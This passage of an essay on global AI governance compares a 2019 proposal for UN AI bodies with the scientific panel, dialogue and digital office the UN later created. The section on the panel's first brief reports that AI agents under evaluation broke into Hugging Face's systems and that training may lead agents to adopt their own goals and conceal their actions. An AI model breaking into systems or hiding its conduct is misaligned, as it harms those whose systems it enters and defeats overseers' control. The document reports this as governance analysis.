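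Their better reply is that a central body need not cover all of AI. It could cover a linked set of dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare, or the computing hardware on which nearly every use depends. States could also centralise some functions and leave others dispersed. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals into seven models and lists scientific consensus-building and policy coordination separately. The submission's IPAI and its coordinator fit those two models respectively, and a government could reasonably support one without the other.

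Addressing the economic complaints about fragmentation does not require a UN regime either. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a patchwork of laws and standards that raises compliance costs and makes it harder to deploy AI across borders. Writers for ProMarket, an economics publication, argue that divergent rules hurt small firms most, because only large ones can afford to stay in every market. These costs are real, but governments could reduce many of them by recognising each other's tests and certificates, though this could still leave cyberwarfare without any rules.

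A bigger obstacle is that the leading AI powers might not join. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that these states might be the most averse to global regulation, and that they had already resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. The United States had also vetoed the Franco-Canadian panel at the G7, after which the talks moved to the OECD. An agency with binding rules would presumably meet more resistance than a scientific panel with no power over anyone.

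The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the most ambitious recent case for a centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the programme behind it with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the Beijing-based Conference. The report proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly that would set standards and have some power of implementation and oversight. International conventions could gradually turn its standards into obligations for states. The report also calls for binding channels to resolve disputes, including between governments and companies. The 2019 submission contained no enforcement proposals as specific as these.

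The argument for all this is again that AI risks cross borders and that only the UN has nearly every state as a member. As evidence of urgency, the report cites a rise in AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, though part of that rise may reflect closer attention and far wider use of AI. A more basic weakness is political. The report condemns export controls and rule-making by "small cliques", language that is unlikely to win over the US government. It also praises China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would add another forum to a field that the report already describes as too fragmented.

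Klein and Patrick (2024) expected a "regime complex", in which several institutions cover different functions, rather than a single solution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further, arguing that after 2025 global governance of AI is no longer the goal and that companies should learn to navigate incompatible national rules. That may be a fair description and decent advice for a company, but it does not show that fragmented rules are good enough for risks that no single government can manage.

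Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, is more hopeful than either, and thinks that talk of a race between the United States and China makes the outlook seem bleaker than it is. If he is right, a regime could begin with willing states, and the great powers could join later. This would work better for shared research or help for poorer countries than for limits on the most advanced systems, which would lose much of their purpose if a leading country stayed out.

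The remaining dispute is over whether a central body could keep up with the technology. The submission proposed reviewing AI principles every three years. That would update the text of the rules, but it wouldn't change who takes part or how they make rules, which is where the ILO had trouble. Cihon and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule or mandate lapses unless states renew it. The danger of a sunset clause is that any state that regrets joining can wait for the rule or mandate to lapse. Maas returned to the problem of keeping up in a later book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, arguing that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and the politics between institutions. Loose arrangements also have trouble adapting, as the HFC case shows.

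### Monitoring first

Cihon and colleagues did not settle these disputes. They recommended watching the existing patchwork before deciding whether to centralise, with three things to monitor:

- conflict: whether the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other
- coordination: whether the bodies take steps to complement each other
- catalyst: whether they fill gaps in governance without being told to

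The paper suggested surveys of experts and officials, maps of the links between institutions, and software that searches official texts for contradictions. The OECD or the UN's Chief Executives Board could review the results regularly. This plan is sensible and much cheaper than founding an agency. But it sets no threshold for deciding that the patchwork of institutions has failed, so a government that dislikes central rules could always ask for more monitoring. The paper already reported "growing governance failures" in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare.

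Waiting also makes later consolidation harder, because each year without a central body gives existing forums time to acquire staff, members and habits. In July 2026, Kyosovska, Renda and Wyckoff reported in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that participants at a meeting had agreed that fragmentation can create problems without deliberate mapping and coordination, and that the emphasis should be on building on what already exists. The mapping was still in progress more than six years after Cihon and colleagues proposed it.

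## What the UN built later, compared with the proposal

In February 2026, seven years after the submission, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The UN now also has a yearly meeting on AI governance and an office for digital technology. None of the three bodies that Kemp and colleagues proposed exists as they described it, although the scientific panel is fairly close to one of them.

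### From the 2019 report to the 2025 resolution

In May 2020, UN Secretary-General Guterres responded to the Digital Cooperation Panel's report with his *Road map for Digital Cooperation*. He noted that the recommendation on AI had drawn hundreds of responses. He wrote that developing countries were largely absent from the main AI forums, that more than 160 sets of AI principles had no common platform, and that public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. He announced that he would appoint an envoy on technology and set up an advisory body on AI with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society.

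Guterres did not form the AI Advisory Body until October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The delay suggests that the new chatbots did more than the Roadmap to bring it about. The body's members served in a personal capacity, whereas the Roadmap's plan included seats for member states.

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills and capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Its main complaint was about representation. Seven countries belonged to all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 belonged to none.

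Governments took up the first two recommendations that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted with its Pact for the Future. Settling the details took another 11 months, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly created both bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the two bodies back through the same steps to the Roadmap.

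Amandeep Singh Gill, who ran the Digital Cooperation Panel's secretariat with Jovan Kurbalija, became the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2022. He now heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which coordinates the new scientific panel's secretariat.

### The IPAI and the UN Scientific Panel

| | IPAI, as proposed in 2019 | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Intergovernmental | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
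| Full reports | Every three years | Every year |
| Reports in between | Quick special reports | Thematic briefs |
| Main work | Measuring and forecasting AI progress | Synthesising existing research |
| Military AI | Included | Excluded |

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats, according to Digital Watch. ODET, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended a list of members for the General Assembly to appoint. The Assembly's rules allow at most two members with the same nationality or employer, exclude UN staff, and require members to disclose conflicts of interest.

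A May 2025 draft of the resolution would have given governments more control over the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a 20-member committee would have appointed the experts, and states would have nominated and elected half of that committee. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that his side wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel and more say over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

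The richer countries largely won, and neither governments nor UN officials approve the panel's findings. This lets the experts publish quickly and bluntly, but the panel lacks the main advantage of the IPCC model, which is that governments themselves approve the text. The panel's independence from companies is less certain, as Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms.

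The Assembly held a recorded vote on the appointments because the United States asked for one. It approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In another statement, quoted by the newspaper Inquirer, the United States said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence.

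The United States reacted strongly against a panel that cannot make rules for anyone. The legal form mattered because the Assembly could create the panel by resolution, much as it created UNEP, without the consent of the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. But the panel got little money. The Assembly asked for support "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations, whereas Kemp and colleagues had wanted a "well-resourced regime".

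The largest difference between the two designs is that the UN's excludes military AI, and with it several problems on the researchers' lists, including cyberwarfare.

Civilian and military AI are already hard to separate. On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the company's systems that summer while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the breach partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The experts were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. They suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective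 security. The panel's remit would not have covered the same breach if an army's agents had carried it out.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, a few days before the Dialogue opened. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. The experts also said that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, added that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Kemp and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2019.

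In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the preliminary report's definition of AI avoids any reference to the people who develop and train the systems. He acknowledges that the experts elsewhere trace harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The wording could matter for the polluter-pays rule that the submission favoured, because a government that borrows the definition for a law would still need to specify who the polluter is.

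### The three-year cycle

The Scientific Panel's figures are evidence against a full assessment every three years. The panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Between one IPAI assessment and the next, that complexity would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster rate. Even between yearly reports, it would grow three- to eightfold.

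If the IPAI had started work in early 2019, its first full assessment would have appeared in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and its second in early 2025. Governments would have written their first rules for chatbots between the two assessments.

A three-year cycle looked quick at the time. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's at three.

Working quickly carries risks for the Scientific Panel too. Its members wrote the preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The brief on the Hugging Face breach came out within months of the incident, as an advance unedited version. An error in such a brief could weaken the panel's authority, which it has barely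 had time to establish. But a slower panel would have missed the period in which governments and companies were deciding how to respond.

### What became of the Franco-Canadian panel

After the American veto, the talks moved to the OECD and led to the Global Partnership on AI. France, Canada and 13 other founding members launched it in June 2020, with a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris. The United States was among the founders, and American officials presented the partnership partly as a way for democracies to counter China. In 2024 the members merged it with the OECD's work on AI.

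The partnership ran projects on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. It did not regularly assess the whole field, and it never became the truly intergovernmental body that Kemp and colleagues had hoped for. The AI Advisory Body treated it as one of several possible partners for a UN panel. The United States accepted a smaller group without China but later opposed a UN panel in which every country had a say in appointments.

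### The coordinator, the Dialogue and the UN's digital office

The proposed coordinator was supposed to align existing rules and prompt new treaties. The UN has spread parts of the work of aligning rules across several places, but it has not given anyone the job of prompting new treaties.

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a meeting of up to two days a year. At the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The outcome was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

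- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access
- gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

A government could endorse all four without changing any policy. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs also recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments therefore still had not agreed on whether AI needs a central institution, the question the submission had not addressed.

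The national statements differed more than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the main bloc of developing countries with China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights law. Access to the technology was the only shared theme that the article described as likely to produce commitments.

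If shipping and road authorities wrote conflicting rules for remote operators, a minister could raise the conflict at the Dialogue and others might agree that it was a problem, but nobody would have the job of drafting a common definition afterwards. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a more demanding task because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact that September. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

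The AI Advisory Body's proposed AI office was closer to the coordinator. It would have reported to the Secretary-General and linked UN agencies with outside bodies. Its first tasks would have included reviewing AI policies around the world, while a separate standards exchange would have kept a register of definitions and looked for gaps. Kemp and colleagues wanted a coordinator to do much of this, but also to have the power to initiate treaties. In the 2025 resolution, governments asked the Secretary-General to draw on existing staff, including an inter-agency UN working group on AI, instead of creating the office.

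ODET has since taken on part of the proposed coordinator's role, despite some distrust. Oweke reports that governments did not want to give it the Scientific Panel's secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and for shrinking donations. As a compromise, ODET coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. This may improve order within the UN, but the coordinator was also meant to cover the conventions of the Council of Europe, which is outside the UN system.

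The AI Advisory Body also considered a full international AI agency, as its terms of reference required, and recommended against one for the time being. Its members wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". They found that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

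But they did say when an agency might become necessary. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. This is more specific than anything in the submission, and it gives governments the kind of threshold that Cihon and colleagues' monitoring plan lacked.

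In its September 2026 brief, the Scientific Panel found that stopping the Hugging Face breach was no assurance that people could reliably keep control of AI agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. A government that wants an agency could argue that the prospect described in the first trigger now exists, and an opponent could reply that people did stop this breach. The Advisory Body did not specify who would decide between them, saying only that any formal process was up to member states.

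### UNAIRO, the capacity network and the global fund

The UN has no counterpart to UNAIRO. The UN University and several UN agencies study AI or train officials to use it, but no UN laboratory develops AI with pooled government money.

The AI Advisory Body shared UNAIRO's aim of technology in the public interest but proposed a cheaper way to pursue it. A network would link training and research centres, ideally one or two in each region, and give researchers access to computing power and data. The members called this a "distributed-CERN". A global fund would help pay for it. One example was a small or medium-sized model that trains farmers in their own language, which a commercial developer might never build.

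*Governing AI for Humanity* says that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. It explicitly rules out promising access to such hardware as unrealistic, because even rich countries and companies struggle to get it. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of cost, which the 2019 submission left open, but it also drops UNAIRO's second task, basic research on AI. The nearest equivalent is that the proposed fund's remit includes paying for safety tools.

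Governments then weakened the proposed fund. In the Compact's section on AI, *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the fund into account, and sought investment mainly from companies and philanthropists.

### Who gets a vote

The UN has not adopted the submission's idea of ILO-style voting anywhere in its AI work. Companies, universities and civil society groups can attend and speak at the Dialogue but have no vote. More than 1,000 organisations took part in 2026. The first Dialogue had nothing to vote on. At the second, governments will negotiate the common understandings among themselves, taking outside contributions into account. Only states voted on the members of the Scientific Panel.

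At the Dialogue, a union or a developer of AI models has no vote and can only try to persuade others. This avoids the difficult question of which groups deserve votes and how many, but it also gives governments less reason to accommodate these groups when their interests conflict.

### Descent, resemblance and influence

A series of official documents connects the Digital Cooperation Panel to the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, but the connection is loose because the Digital Cooperation Panel recommended neither body. The advisory body first appears in the Roadmap, and the scientific panel appears only later, with the AI Advisory Body, whose members cited the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents.

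The Scientific Panel resembles the IPAI, but many people had the same idea, including the French and Canadian governments before the submission and Ho and colleagues after it. Anyone who wanted governments to agree on the facts about AI was likely to think of the IPCC.

No document in this series shows that the submission influenced the outcome. Neither the text of the Roadmap nor the summary and recommendations of *Governing AI for Humanity* mention it. Resolution 79/325 does not mention it either, but the resolution cites only earlier UN resolutions, so the omission is weak evidence. Influence through people would also be hard to trace. Gill may have read the paper, since he helped run the secretariat to which the researchers addressed it, and the AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions of its own.

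The UN has adopted none of the three parts of the 2019 proposal that were least common at the time: a body to prompt treaties, a public laboratory, and votes for groups other than states. These differences are better evidence about the proposal's influence than the fact that the UN doesn't mention it.
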